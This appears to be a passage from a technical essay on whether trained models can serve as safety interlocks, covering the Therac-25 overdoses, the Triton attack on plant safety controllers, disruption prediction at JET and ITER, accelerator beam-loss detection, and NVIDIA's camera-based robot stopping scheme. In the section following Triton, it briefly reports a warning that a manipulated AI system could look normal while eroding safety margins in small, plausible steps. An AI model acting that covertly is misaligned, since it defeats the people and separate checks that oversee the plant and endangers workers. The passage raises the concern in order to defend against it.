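| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, surgery, minor disability |
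| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications after five months |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | Brain injury; died after three weeks |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died of complications in April, already terminally ill |

Three of the deaths were linked to the overdoses. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant and the Canadian regulator both asked for an independent device to confirm the turntable's position. AECL did not install one, and four more patients received overdoses.

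The Therac-20 contained the same fault that killed two people in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students used the machine. The students' unusual edits on the console triggered the fault, but the protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does.

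This software was poorly made. One person wrote it over several years with very little documentation, so the accidents do not show that well-made software would have failed too. But the hardware on the Therac-20 worked even though nobody knew about the fault and testing had not revealed it. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients before its first accident. By the rule of three, 500 patients without an overdose would support only the claim that the overdose rate was below about one in 170.

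*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) reports that software still often replaces hardware backups in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. Where the backups remain, software often controls them.

### Changing a rule and retraining a model

Suppose the tank's engineers lower the high-high limit from 50 to 48 bar. The output changes only for readings between 48 and 50 bar, and a reviewer can see this from one line of the program.

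Retraining a network has no such boundary, because it can change every weight at once and each weight affects the output for a wide range of inputs. If engineers retrain a robot's camera model because it missed a person in a reflective jacket, the new version may miss someone who is kneeling, and a list of the changed weights would not show this. The engineers can run both versions on stored pictures and examine every case where their outputs differ, but this tests only those pictures.

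A learned controller must be validated again each time it is retrained. The FDA similarly insisted that AECL rigorously test its conventional software after every modification. A plant that discovers a gap in its model must then either run with a known weakness or wait for a new version to pass validation. Adding a fixed rule that covers the gap may be quicker.

The difference is smaller for large conventional programs. The Therac-25's routines communicated through shared variables, so a change in one could affect another, and the FDA asked AECL to analyse these interactions. Engineers can at least analyse code this way. Leveson and Turner also recommend recording the reason for each design decision, so that nobody later undoes it by accident. Engineers can do this for a trip limit, but not for the individual weights of a network, because nobody chose them.

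A learned controller's behaviour can also change without retraining, for example if a new sensor has slightly different noise or a new version of a software library rounds numbers differently. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, therefore applies configuration control (the formal tracking of versions and changes) to data, algorithm development, operating systems and third-party libraries as well as the safety system's own code.

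### Models that keep learning in service

A model that learns in service changes without anyone separately deciding to change it. If it updates every night, any validation that takes longer than a day will finish after the model has already changed.

The data are also a problem because nearly all readings from a working plant are normal. The model continually trains on normal operation and almost never on demands, so it could gradually lose its ability to detect a demand while its everyday accuracy improves.

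An interlock that learns from recent readings can lose its independence from the controller. Suppose a learned controller slowly raises a tank's working pressure because this increases output. The interlock may come to treat the higher pressure as normal, whereas a fixed high-high limit would still trip at the same pressure. This can happen even if the two models have different designs, suppliers and sensors, because the interlock learns from readings that reflect the controller's mistake.

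Learning in service also has potential benefits. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada as writing that AI could "be dynamically retrained to benefit from new information and experience". A plant can get much of this benefit, somewhat later, from the offline retraining that Myklebust and colleagues propose.

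### Triton and deliberate interference

An attacker can also cause faults in a controller and an interlock at the same time. In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The attackers reached the safety system through the plant's other networks and gained control of the devices that shut the plant down in an emergency. The malware contained bugs, and several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into its safe state. The investigation of that shutdown uncovered the attack.

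Nobody was hurt in the Triton attack, partly because the attackers made mistakes. The FBI calls it the first attack designed to allow physical damage, environmental harm and loss of life if a plant ran in an unsafe condition. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks, locking the controllers in cabinets, and using gateways that let data out but not in.

The equipment in this attack was vulnerable without a trained model. A model would give the plant more to protect, including the training data, the supplier's tools and the model file. Engineers can confirm that the file in service matches the approved copy, but they cannot tell by reading the approved copy whether anyone tampered with it earlier. A model that uses dozens of signals also depends on the integrity of each one. Regular retraining requires a route for installing new versions, which a pressure switch and a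 relay do not need. Koelemij warns that a manipulated AI system can appear to work normally while it reduces the plant's safety margins in small, plausible steps. A separate interlock that the AI cannot alter limits how far it can reduce them.

### Separation forbids sharing, not learning

Defenders of learned interlocks can accept all of this and still argue that separation is meant to prevent shared causes of failure, not to exclude a particular technology. A model trained independently, on its own data and sensors, might then qualify. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) says that diverse redundant learned components would need different models, training data and development teams. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that such independence is difficult to demonstrate.

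Experiments support the warning. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers with increasingly different data, architectures and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. If two such networks have the same low error rate, each is wrong in about 60 percent of the cases where the other is wrong. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but still did not make them independent. The experiments used small academic image sets, so the exact figure may not apply to a plant.

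Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, found a similar pattern in a driving simulator. A single model was wrong on about 19 percent of objects, counting both missed objects and false detections. Five different models using one camera were all wrong on about 4 percent, compared with the 0.03 percent expected if each were wrong a fifth of the time and their errors were independent. One model using five cameras was wrong in every view on about 10 percent. Two models from the same YOLO family were both wrong on about 16 percent of objects, but pairing one of them with a model of a different design halved this to 8 percent.

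These networks all performed the same task. A controller that sets valves and an interlock that detects danger have different tasks, so their errors may overlap less. These experiments do not measure that overlap, and a developer who relies on it being smaller would have to measure it. An interlock that uses a different physical principle is easier to justify. For example, if the learned controller works from pressure and flow readings, a mechanical pressure switch with its own connection to the tank shares neither its data nor its sensors.

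A second reply is that conventional channels also share faults. According to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, IEC 61508 assumes that 0.5 to 5 percent of failures in duplicated programmable electronics have a shared cause, and 1 to 10 percent in field equipment such as valves. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derived such fractions from operating experience in the oil and gas industry and reported higher values than many other sources. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reviews theory and experiments showing that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, often because of gaps in a shared specification, although using several versions can still improve reliability.

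The second reply shows that nobody should demand that a learned interlock be perfectly independent. But the percentages in IEC 61508 are much lower than 60 percent, and they describe equipment failures. Two identical copies of a conventional program share all its programming errors. Engineers can accept this for the comparison with the high-high limit, which they can check completely, but for a learned interlock they need evidence of independence.

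## Learned triggers in fusion machines and particle accelerators

Pressure in the gas tank has to pass the high-high limit before the tank can burst, so checking it against that limit always gives some warning. Some hazards in fusion machines and particle accelerators have no such measurement, because trouble can build up as a pattern across several signals while each one still looks normal. By the time one signal crosses its limit, it may be too late to act. A model trained on past failures might recognise the pattern sooner.

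The main argument for letting a learned component trigger a shutdown is that it might detect subtle changes before a failure, adding to what existing machine protection can do. Edelen, Mayes and colleagues (2018) made this argument for accelerators in *Opportunities in Machine Learning for Particle Accelerators*. They also noted that none of the learning systems that laboratories tried in the late 1980s and 1990s became a routine part of an accelerator's main control system. Since then, several laboratories have compared trained models with fixed limits on hundreds of real failures.

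### Disruptions

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that it conducts electricity. The plasma carries a large current, up to 15 million amperes in ITER. In a disruption, the plasma becomes unstable and collapses. *The ITER disruption mitigation trigger*, by Pautasso, de Vries and colleagues, describes the usual sequence. The plasma loses its heat in about a millisecond, and then its current dies away, which should take at least 35 milliseconds in ITER. The heat can damage the wall, and the changing current produces strong forces in the surrounding metal. Some electrons may also reach very high energies and melt the surface where they land.

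A mitigation system injects a large quantity of gas or frozen pellets so that the plasma's energy leaves as light spread over the whole wall, but it cannot save the plasma. The mitigation trigger is the decision to fire the injectors. A demand here is a disruption severe enough to cause damage.

Pautasso and colleagues expect 20 to 30 milliseconds to pass between the command and its effect on ITER's plasma, while Chen and colleagues expect the whole response to take about 15 milliseconds. A trigger that waits for the heat to escape is therefore too late to soften the heat loss, so full protection requires predicting that loss. A trigger that waits for the current to fall may use up most of the time that remains.

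JET, a large European tokamak in England, fired its gas injectors when measurements crossed fixed limits. *Overview of disruptions with JET-ILW* (Gerasimov, 2020) reports that the main limit applied to the "locked mode", a magnetic distortion that has stopped rotating with the plasma. The other limits detected disruptions that had already begun. A long-lasting locked mode preceded about 75 percent of disruptions, but it also appeared in 10 percent of the pulses (runs of the machine) that ended harmlessly. No setting of the locked-mode limit could catch every disruption in time without also stopping healthy pulses.

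### APODIS

JET's best-known trained predictor was APODIS, the Advanced Predictor of Disruptions. Vega, Dormido-Canto and colleagues (2012), in *Results of the JET Real-Time Disruption Predictor in the ITER-Like Wall Campaigns*, describe how it worked:

1. It read seven signals every millisecond: the plasma's current, density, internal inductance (which reflects how the current is distributed), locked-mode amplitude, input power, radiated power, and the rate of change of its stored energy.
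2. Every 32 milliseconds, it reduced each signal to two numbers, its average and a measure of its fluctuations.
3. Three classifiers scored the three most recent sets of 14 numbers. Each was a support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary between two groups of examples.
4. A fourth classifier combined the three scores into "disruptive" or "safe".

The developers trained APODIS on 125 unintended disruptions and 100 safe pulses. They compared 7,500 versions with different settings and different random selections of safe pulses. On later pulses, APODIS caught 213 of 228 disruptions and raised false alarms in 183 of 3,578 safe pulses.

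JET then replaced its carbon wall with a metal one, which changed how the plasma behaved. The developers kept using the old model without retraining it. Between August 2011 and July 2012, the model caught 300 of 305 unintended disruptions (98.4 percent), with an average warning time of 426 milliseconds. It raised false alarms in six of 651 safe pulses (0.9 percent).

In four of the six false alarms, a minor disruption had occurred and the plasma had recovered. A faulty density signal caused the fifth, and the sixth came just as the current reached the level at which APODIS switched on. The five missed disruptions developed too quickly for a model that updated every 32 milliseconds. A version that updated every millisecond caught all five when the developers ran it on the recorded data.

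However, the 98.4 percent overstates the protection that APODIS could have given, because it includes alarms that came as little as 1 millisecond before the disruption, and JET needed at least 30 milliseconds to act. With 30 milliseconds left, APODIS had recognised 90 percent of disruptions, compared with almost 80 percent for the locked-mode limit. (Vega and colleagues also report that only 13 alarms came later than this, which would make the figure for APODIS 94 percent.) At 90 percent, APODIS missed one demand in ten, which is a PFD of 0.1, the weakest value in the SIL 1 range. During these campaigns, JET also did not act on the alarms and only recorded them for later analysis.

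*Overview of disruption prediction at JET during the ILW experimental campaigns* (Murari, 2015) reports worse results in the next campaigns. The last row of the table shows a new model trained on metal-wall data from 2011 and 2012 and tested on recorded pulses.

| Pulses | Model | Disruptions | Missed | Alarm too late | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon wall, to 2009 | Original | 228 | 6.6% | Not reported | 5.1% |
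| Metal wall, 2011–2012 | Original | 305 | 1.6% | 4.3% (under 30 ms) | 0.9% |
| Metal wall, 2013–2014 | Original | 390 | 14.6% | 2.6% (under 10 ms) | 2.5% |
| Metal wall, 2013–2014 | Retrained | 390 | 9.2% | 10.5% (under 10 ms) | 2.1% |

The original model's share of missed disruptions rose ninefold between the two metal-wall periods. Retraining on newer data reduced the outright misses but produced more late alarms, so the share of disruptions without a usable warning rose from 17 percent to 20 percent. Even on the same machine, one year's result was a poor guide to the next.

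### What fired JET's injectors

From 2018, a system called PETRA triggered gas injection at JET. Stuart, Artaserse and colleagues report in *PETRA* that the system was the only mitigation trigger in all 2,155 pulses for which JET had fully commissioned it. PETRA's protection detectors used fixed rules. According to Gadariya (2021), one detector raised an alarm when the locked-mode amplitude divided by the plasma current stayed above 400 picotesla per ampere for 20 milliseconds.

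PETRA could also run experimental detectors, including learned ones. These ran on separate processor cores, so the protection detectors still met their 2-millisecond deadline if an experimental one took too long. Experimenters could connect them to six of PETRA's eight alarms, but not to the two that triggered the gas injection. JET could update the experimental code after a single test pulse, without fully recommissioning the protection function.

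One of the learned detectors used generative topographic mapping, which condenses many signals into a two-dimensional map with safe and dangerous regions. It worked well on recorded data, but its output was unreliable in real time because the live signals differed in quality from the processed records the developers had used to build it.

*Performance analysis of the centroid method predictor* (2022) describes a simpler learned predictor that did much better. It uses only the locked-mode amplitude divided by the plasma current, and compares each pair of consecutive readings with the average disruptive pair and the average safe pair from its training data. In that paper, it outperformed every detector in PETRA on pulses from June 2019 to March 2020, by all the main statistical measures.

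Gadariya gives the boundary for a predictor of this kind. It amounts to raising an alarm when

present reading + 0.668 × previous reading > 721 picotesla per ampere

For a steady reading, the limit is about 432, close to PETRA's 400. Training set two numbers in a rule that an engineer can check on paper almost as easily as the comparison with high-high, so the objection that trained models are unpredictable hardly applies here. This example also shows that a better rule for an existing signal can provide some of the benefit people expect from a large network.

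### What ITER needs from its trigger

ITER's plasma will hold more than 350 megajoules of heat. Pautasso and colleagues expect the initial heat loss to need mitigation above about 25 megajoules. Heat released as the current falls becomes critical above about 5 million amperes, and the forces on the machine require highly reliable mitigation above about 8 million. They call the trigger reliable if it acts on every plasma that would otherwise cause excessive damage and on no others.

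*Requirements for Triggering the ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (de Vries, Pautasso and colleagues, 2016) describes the trigger as a balanced decision that control can no longer prevent the disruption. The share of disruptions it must catch depends on how often they occur, at what current and energy, and how much stress and erosion the machine can tolerate over its life. At JET, 16.1 percent of pulses ended in an unintended disruption, far above ITER's target for full current. If ITER had 100 damaging disruptions, a trigger that performed as APODIS did in 2011 and 2012 would leave about ten without mitigation, and one that performed as APODIS did in 2013 and 2014 would leave at least 17.

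Pautasso and colleagues found that trained predictors generally catch 80 to 90 percent of disruptions, but they list three weaknesses. The predictors need examples to learn from, so they cannot work from a machine's first day. They are unreliable outside the conditions in their training data. They also become less accurate when the experiments change, as APODIS's later results suggest.

ITER's schedule helps with the first weakness. The machine will start at low current and energy, where it can survive some disruptions without mitigation and record them. But those examples will come from gentler conditions than those in which the trigger matters most. *Development of an efficient real time disruption predictor from scratch on JET* tested a model that starts with almost no data and retrains after every missed disruption. On recordings from the first three metal-wall campaigns, it caught 93.8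 percent of disruptions and gave false alarms in 2.8 percent of safe pulses. With about 300 disruptions, the model would learn from nearly 20 misses. JET could tolerate that many, but each miss at full power could damage ITER.

Part of the warning might instead come from the plasma controllers. Pautasso and colleagues give the example of a controller that uses heating beams to suppress a magnetic instability. It tracks the size of the instability and how much heating power is left, so it needs no archive of past disruptions to report when it is losing control.

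### Who may fire ITER's injectors

*Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes how ITER separates control from protection. The plasma control system runs the experiment, the interlocks protect the machine, and a separate safety system protects people and handles nuclear safety.

In the design that Pautasso and colleagues outline, only the central interlock system can fire the injectors. Plasma control predicts disruptions and can send the interlock a request to fire. It also continually sends the interlock an updated plan for which injectors to use and when. The interlock can also fire without a request, for example if the current exceeds a maximum, and it takes over with a valid plan if plasma control fails.

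A trained predictor would fit naturally into plasma control, where it could add requests while the interlock could still act on its own. But the injection plan is a possible weak point. One option in the outline lets plasma control send a plan with no injectors when it predicts a harmless disruption. If a trained model made that prediction wrongly, the interlock could order injection and no injector would fire. Pautasso and colleagues had not yet settled the details of how plasma control and the interlock would divide these tasks.

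For less urgent faults, ITER gives plasma control a limited time to shut down gently. An abrupt stop puts large mechanical and thermal loads on the machine, so the interlock system has a function called emergency pulse termination, which works as a set of countdowns:

1. A fault sends one of 42 stop codes to the interlock.
2. A table gives the deadline for each of 32 possible actions, such as discharging the magnets or firing the injectors.
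3. Plasma control learns which codes are active and starts to reduce the current and energy.
4. If a second fault has a shorter deadline, the countdown drops to it. It never moves back up during the shutdown.
5. When a countdown reaches zero, the interlock requests the action, whatever plasma control is doing.

Suppose the first fault allows 60 seconds and a second one, 20 seconds later, allows only 10. The countdown then drops from 40 seconds to 10. A learned controller could use the remaining time to bring the plasma down smoothly, but it could not extend the countdown.

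The logic runs entirely on FPGAs and repeats every 100 microseconds. Two copies sit in different server rooms and receive the stop codes, which carry checksums and sequence numbers, over dedicated wires. Karkinsky and colleagues have validated a prototype on a test platform, and ITER will need the system when commissioning of the whole machine starts.

*Evaluation of APODIS Plasma Disruption Predictor within the ITER Real-Time Framework* (Arranz, González and colleagues, May 2026) presents a version of the trained predictor for the framework that ITER provides for real-time control programs. Over four hours and 911,200 predictions, it took about 40 microseconds per prediction on average and 91.82 at most, against a target of 1 millisecond. Before the developers tuned the operating system and network settings, some runs exceeded 1 millisecond.

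This test measured speed, using eight recorded JET pulses repeated 200 times in an emulation of ITER's control environment. It did not measure how many of ITER's disruptions the model would catch, and the slowest run observed is not a proven worst case. But it leaves little doubt that a predictor of this size can be fast enough. The open problem is how accurate it would be on a machine that has not yet produced any examples of disruptions.

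### Sudden beam loss at SuperKEKB

SuperKEKB, a collider in Japan, has a hazard that develops even faster. Its beams circle two 3-kilometre rings about once every 10 microseconds, and sometimes a large part of a beam disappears within a few turns. *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss* (Haigh, Horak and colleagues, 2026) reports that these losses have damaged collimators and about 2 percent of the gates in the Belle II experiment's pixel detector. The experiment has run with that detector switched off ever since. The leading explanation is that dust gets into the beam.

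The existing protection mostly reacts to particles the beam has already lost, and then needs another 20 to 30 microseconds to dump the rest. Recorders along the beam pipe often show the particle bunches swinging from side to side before the loss begins. Haigh and colleagues tested whether this motion could trigger an earlier dump. They used 208 events recorded in the positron ring in 2024, 35 for training and setting the alarm limits and 173 for testing.

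Three of the detectors in the table have no trained parts. Two measure how much the bunch positions vary, and the third is a Kalman filter, a standard formula that estimates how fast a quantity is changing. The others are neural networks that predict the next bunch's position and raise an alarm when the predictions become poor. They learn from the quiet part of each recording, so they need no examples of the loss. "Normalised" detectors first divide each signal by its own recent average. The ranges cover five training runs.

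| Detector | Trained | Earlier than existing-type sensor | At least 28 µs earlier | False alarms in 173 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in position | No | 86% | 32% | 8 |
| Variation, normalised | No | 91% | 50% | 12 |
| Kalman filter | No | 75% | 12% | 0 |
| Large network | Yes | 86–90% | 29–32% | 1 |
| Faster network | Yes | 73–79% | 21–23% | 0–1 |
| Faster network, normalised | Yes | 86–91% | 48–52% | 14–22 |

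A 28-microsecond warning is roughly enough to dump the beam before the loss reaches the experiment. The large network had the best balance of early warnings and false alarms, but it gave that much warning in only about 30 percent of events. In most of the others, an earlier dump might have reduced the damage but not prevented it.

The comparison weakens the claim that only a trained model can detect such a hazard. When Haigh and colleagues set the alarm limits using all 208 events and allowed each detector one false alarm, the Kalman filter warned early in 89 percent of events and the large network in 89 to 90 percent. The network gave at least 28 microseconds of warning in 33 to 34 percent of events, compared with 23 percent for the filter. Most of the improvement over existing protection came from measuring the beam's position, and the network added less. The network's clearer advantage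 was that limits set on 35 events still worked on the other 173.

The false alarm rate is the largest unknown. Each recording covers about 100 turns, or 1 millisecond, so the 173 test events contain less than 0.2 seconds of beam operation. Even if the detectors raised no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be several per second. SuperKEKB had 102 sudden losses in 155 days of operation in 2025 and 2026, so even one false alarm a day would outnumber the real events. Haigh and colleagues propose running the detectors in "shadow mode", where they log alarms without acting on them.

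Changes to the machine also affected performance. After the 2024 run, workers removed a sealant that seemed to be a source of dust, and noise on some signals later rose by up to a factor of three. With the old settings, the Kalman filter was early in only 35 percent of the newer events, compared with 75 to 84 percent for the normalised network. The models for the positron ring do not transfer directly to the nearby electron ring, which had too few events to train new ones.

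It is also unclear whether the networks can run fast enough. The recorders produce about 200 million values per second, and Haigh and colleagues could not complete their hardware study. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics* (Gonski, Ott and colleagues, 2026) describes learned early aborts at SuperKEKB as a possibility, not a system in service.

### Predicting bad pulses at the Spallation Neutron Source

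The Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee fires 60 pulses of protons per second at a mercury target to produce neutrons for research. Equipment faults sometimes produce errant pulses, which lose part of their beam along the way and can damage the accelerator's superconducting section. In 2016 these pulses occurred 10 to 15 times a day, according to *Protection of Accelerator Hardware* (2016), and the conventional protection stopped the beam in 10 to 25 microseconds.

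Researchers want to stop the beam before an errant pulse starts. According to *Uncertainty aware anomaly detection to predict errant beam pulses* (2021), a device about to fail may leave a trace in the pulse before, because nearly all the equipment that accelerates the beam must affect it in some way. That earlier pulse looks normal and crosses no limit, so this case is a purer test of the main argument than the others. A correct prediction would give about 17 milliseconds of warning.

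In *Robust Errant Beam Prognostics with Conditional Modeling for Particle Accelerators* (2023), Rajput, Schram and colleagues trained a network to compare each pulse with a known normal one. The network also received eight beam settings, because operators change them and each change alters the shape of a normal pulse. The accelerator's operators would accept false alarms on at most 0.1 percent of normal pulses. Within that limit, the network caught 33 percent of the pulses that preceded a fault, ranging from 21 to 40 percent across eight configurations. Separate models for each configuration averaged 24 percent.

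An earlier model seemed to perform better when the training and test data contained the same type of fault. *Review of Time Series Forecasting Methods and Their Applications to Particle Accelerators* (2022) reports that it caught more than 64 percent of these faults, with false alarms below 0.05 percent. The detection rate fell to 45 percent on a different type of fault. Rajput and colleagues have not tested their model on gradual changes such as ageing components.

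The accelerator fires about 5.2 million pulses a day. If the model checked them all, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 5,200 false alarms a day, against three to five errant pulses caught. If each alarm cancels a single pulse, the facility loses 0.1 percent of its beam. If each alarm stops the machine for one second, the downtime that the 2022 review gives for a predicted fault, the false alarms would take up about 86 minutes a day, or 6 percent of the time. The facility aims to be available more than 95 percent of the time, so these stops would use up its whole downtime allowance.

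None of these accelerator models had aborted a beam when their developers published the results. At the Spallation Neutron Source, a conventional monitor that compares the current at two points still aborts the beam, though the researchers there were working towards automatic aborts with their model. The SuperKEKB study used only recordings.

### Why equipment is an easier case than people

All of these proposals keep the conventional protection in place, so even a model that catches only a third of errant pulses can be worth having. If the model were the only protection, its PFD would be about 0.67, far too high even for SIL 1.

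Laboratories can also learn from failures that would be unacceptable if people were at risk. JET had 305 unintended disruptions in a single year, which gave its researchers many real demands on which to compare APODIS with the locked-mode limit. Developers cannot let a robot strike 125 people to collect training examples, so they have to use staged or simulated demands instead. The JET detector that worked on stored data but not on live signals shows the risk of relying on such substitutes.

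## Cameras and trained models that stop robots and vehicles

A light curtain is a row of light beams across the opening of a robot's work area, and it stops the robot when anything interrupts a beam. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor and stops the robot when it detects something closer than a set distance. Neither device can tell a person from a pallet, but this doesn't matter because both stop the robot for any object they detect. The decision is as simple as comparing the gas tank's reading with its high-high limit.

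Safeguards can take up floor space and stop machines unnecessarily. The Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník says fences take up room around machines and complicate the layout. A light curtain also has to stand well away from the machine, because someone walking at 1.6 metres per second gets 80 centimetres closer if the robot needs half a second to stop. According to the chip company NVIDIA, autonomous forklifts can slow to a crawl or stop inside a truck trailer because their sensors wrongly detect the cargo and the trailer's walls as obstacles.

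A sensor that recognised people could ignore pallets. But people kneel, carry boxes and stand half hidden behind shelves, and no engineer can write a rule that covers all of this, so the sensor has to be trained on pictures. *PROTECT*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a prototype camera system of this kind and presents it as an improvement on light barriers.

Sensors that do not recognise people are improving too. Machine builders grade safety functions under ISO 13849, which has five performance levels, from a to e. Level c allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours, and level d allows one, the same limit as SIL 2. Robotics & Automation News (2023) describes a level c 3D safety camera that lets a robot keep working until someone's head enters its work area. The Norwegian company Sonair (2026) has a level d certificate for an ultrasonic sensor. Trained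 models therefore compete with these devices as well as with fences.

### NVIDIA's "outside-in" scheme

NVIDIA calls protection by a robot's own sensors "inside-out" and protection by cameras on the building "outside-in". A camera on a wall can cover the space behind a shelf or a blind corner. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* explains two sample applications, one of which keeps a humanoid robot away from people:

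1. Cameras send video to a trained network that finds people and robots in each picture. Further software tracks them and calculates the distance between them.
2. A fixed rule turns each distance into an event: "safe" above 2 metres, "warning" between 1 and 2, and "critical" below 1.
3. Another program combines the events from different cameras, discards late ones and passes on those that reach a confidence threshold.
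4. A decision program converts a warning into a command to slow down and a critical event into an emergency stop.
5. The command travels over a network to a receiver, which collects commands for 100 milliseconds and carries out the most cautious one.
6. After a fault, the decision program repeats its fail-safe commands until someone releases it.

The decision program can run on the main processor or on a "functional safety island", a part of the chip with its own power, clock and connections. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of SIL 3. The receiver in the guide only simulates the robot's side, so the installer still has to connect the command to a real stop circuit.

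Someone walking towards a stationary robot covers the last metre in about 0.6 seconds. The receiver's window can take up to 0.1 seconds of that, which leaves only about 0.5 seconds for the camera, the network, the other programs and the robot's brakes. An installer can choose larger distances, but the robot will then slow down and stop more often.

The conventional steps can contain errors too. The guide tells programmers to send one command per batch of events and not to let a harmless event overwrite an earlier critical one. But its printed example goes through the batch in order and keeps the last result, so if one person is half a metre from the robot and the next entry is for someone 5 metres away, it sends "normal operation". A reviewer can find this mistake in a few lines of code and fix it by keeping the most severe event.

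### What the checks catch

Two programs check the trained part of the system. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes the first, which learns how each camera's picture normally looks, including its brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. This program reports a camera as invalid if its picture differs from normal for long enough. At startup, it treats every camera as untrusted until a run of good pictures arrives. The second checks whether the perception software is running and producing sensible data.

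| Fault | Check | Response of the sample programs |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, fogged or unfocused lens; lost video | Camera monitor | Ignore that camera's events; go to the safe state if all cameras fail |
| Crashed model or malformed output | Perception monitor (preview) | Log events without acting on them |
| No contact with the program that forwards events | Heartbeat every 2 seconds | Go to the safe state, after about 20 seconds by default |
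| Clear picture, but the model does not recognise the person | None | Continue |

The system responds weakly to a crashed model. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.3 call the perception monitor a preview and say that it must not trigger a safe state. If the monitor reports a fault, the decision programs stop acting on events, but nothing orders the robot to stop. The sample receiver keeps its last command when no new one arrives, so a robot in normal operation would continue until another timeout acted. A permission to move that expires unless renewed would be safer. The 20-second heartbeat limit is also very long for a machine near people, although a separate limit on the age of decisions may act sooner.

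According to NVIDIA's overview of the scheme, the decision program falls back to a safe state when the camera monitor detects a problem, such as a blocked camera. But the guide's sample programs discard the events from the affected camera and latch the safe state only when all sensors have failed. If just one camera covers a corner, an installer would have to make the system stop when that camera is lost.

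None of these checks catches a confident wrong answer. Suppose a worker in a reflective jacket kneels beside the robot in good light, and the network misclassifies the worker as a stack of boxes. The picture is sharp and the software is running, but no critical event is registered, so the decision program does not act. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) makes the same point about cars, that conventional functional safety analysis was not designed to deal with such errors.

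NVIDIA's camera monitor looks for "out-of-distribution" input, which normally means data unlike the model's training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list detecting such data as one of the things needed to demonstrate safety throughout a system's life. But NVIDIA's monitor compares each picture with that camera's usual image statistics, not with the network's training data. An unusual posture in an otherwise normal picture would hardly change its brightness or sharpness.

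Extra cameras help when one of them has a better view. But a single model can be wrong in every view at once, as Nagao and Machida's simulator experiment showed. The confidence threshold in step 3 can also make the system less safe, because it removes uncertain detections of real people along with false detections.

A good safety processor cannot make up for a model's misses. Suppose the robot has to stop for someone once an hour, and the network misses one person in 1,000. The safety function then fails dangerously 10⁻³ times per hour, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 3. Even to meet the limit for Performance Level d, the network could miss at most one person in a million.

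### The forklift application

NVIDIA's other sample application can mute a forklift's own safety sensors so that it can work at full speed. The decision program mutes them when the cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and no people are in the trailer or near its entrance, and switches them back on when a person appears. The model can therefore block a safety trip.

The sample logic counts the people in the trailer by adding one when a person crosses a virtual line on the way in and subtracting one when a person crosses it on the way out. If the network misses someone for the second it takes to cross the line, the count stays at zero for as long as that person remains in the trailer. A missed exit keeps the count above zero and leaves the forklift's sensors on unnecessarily.

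NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* adds that the application is for one forklift at a time, because commands may not reach the right forklift when two are in the area.

The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for this application, which is an earlier step than certifying a product. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory can check a customer's system, but the customer then has to take the results to a separate certification body. Version 1.3 is an early-access release, and NVIDIA says some of its features should not be used in production.

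### A low-cost design aimed at Performance Level d

In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a recognised safety level with two inexpensive computer boards. Each board has its own memory and power supply, processes the camera images independently and can trigger a stop. The boards exchange heartbeat signals and measure each other's voltages. This design follows Category 3 of ISO 13849, which requires that a single fault not disable the safety function.

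The language model in the title works only at the design stage. It reads the standard and helps produce a rule, which engineers then have to verify. While the robot is running, a small vision network finds people and ordinary code applies the rule:

distance ≥ maximum approach speed × response time + 1.5 × robot's braking distance

The rule shows why the verification matters. Suppose a person and a robot approach each other at 1.6 metres per second each. The system responds in 58 milliseconds, and the robot then brakes evenly to a stop in half a second, covering 40 centimetres. The rule requires a separation of about 79 centimetres, but its margin for the robot's braking distance does not cover the 80 centimetres the person walks while the robot brakes, so the two need almost 1.4 metres. An engineer can find such an omission on paper and add the missing term.

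Huang and colleagues timed 10,000 cycles in three scenes: one worker in clear view, one partly hidden, and a group of two or more. The average response took 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the slowest took 58. They call the slowest time the worst-case execution time, but it is only the longest they observed. In the first scene, the slowest camera, network and processing times add up to 76 milliseconds, so a response could take that long if all three occurred in the same cycle.

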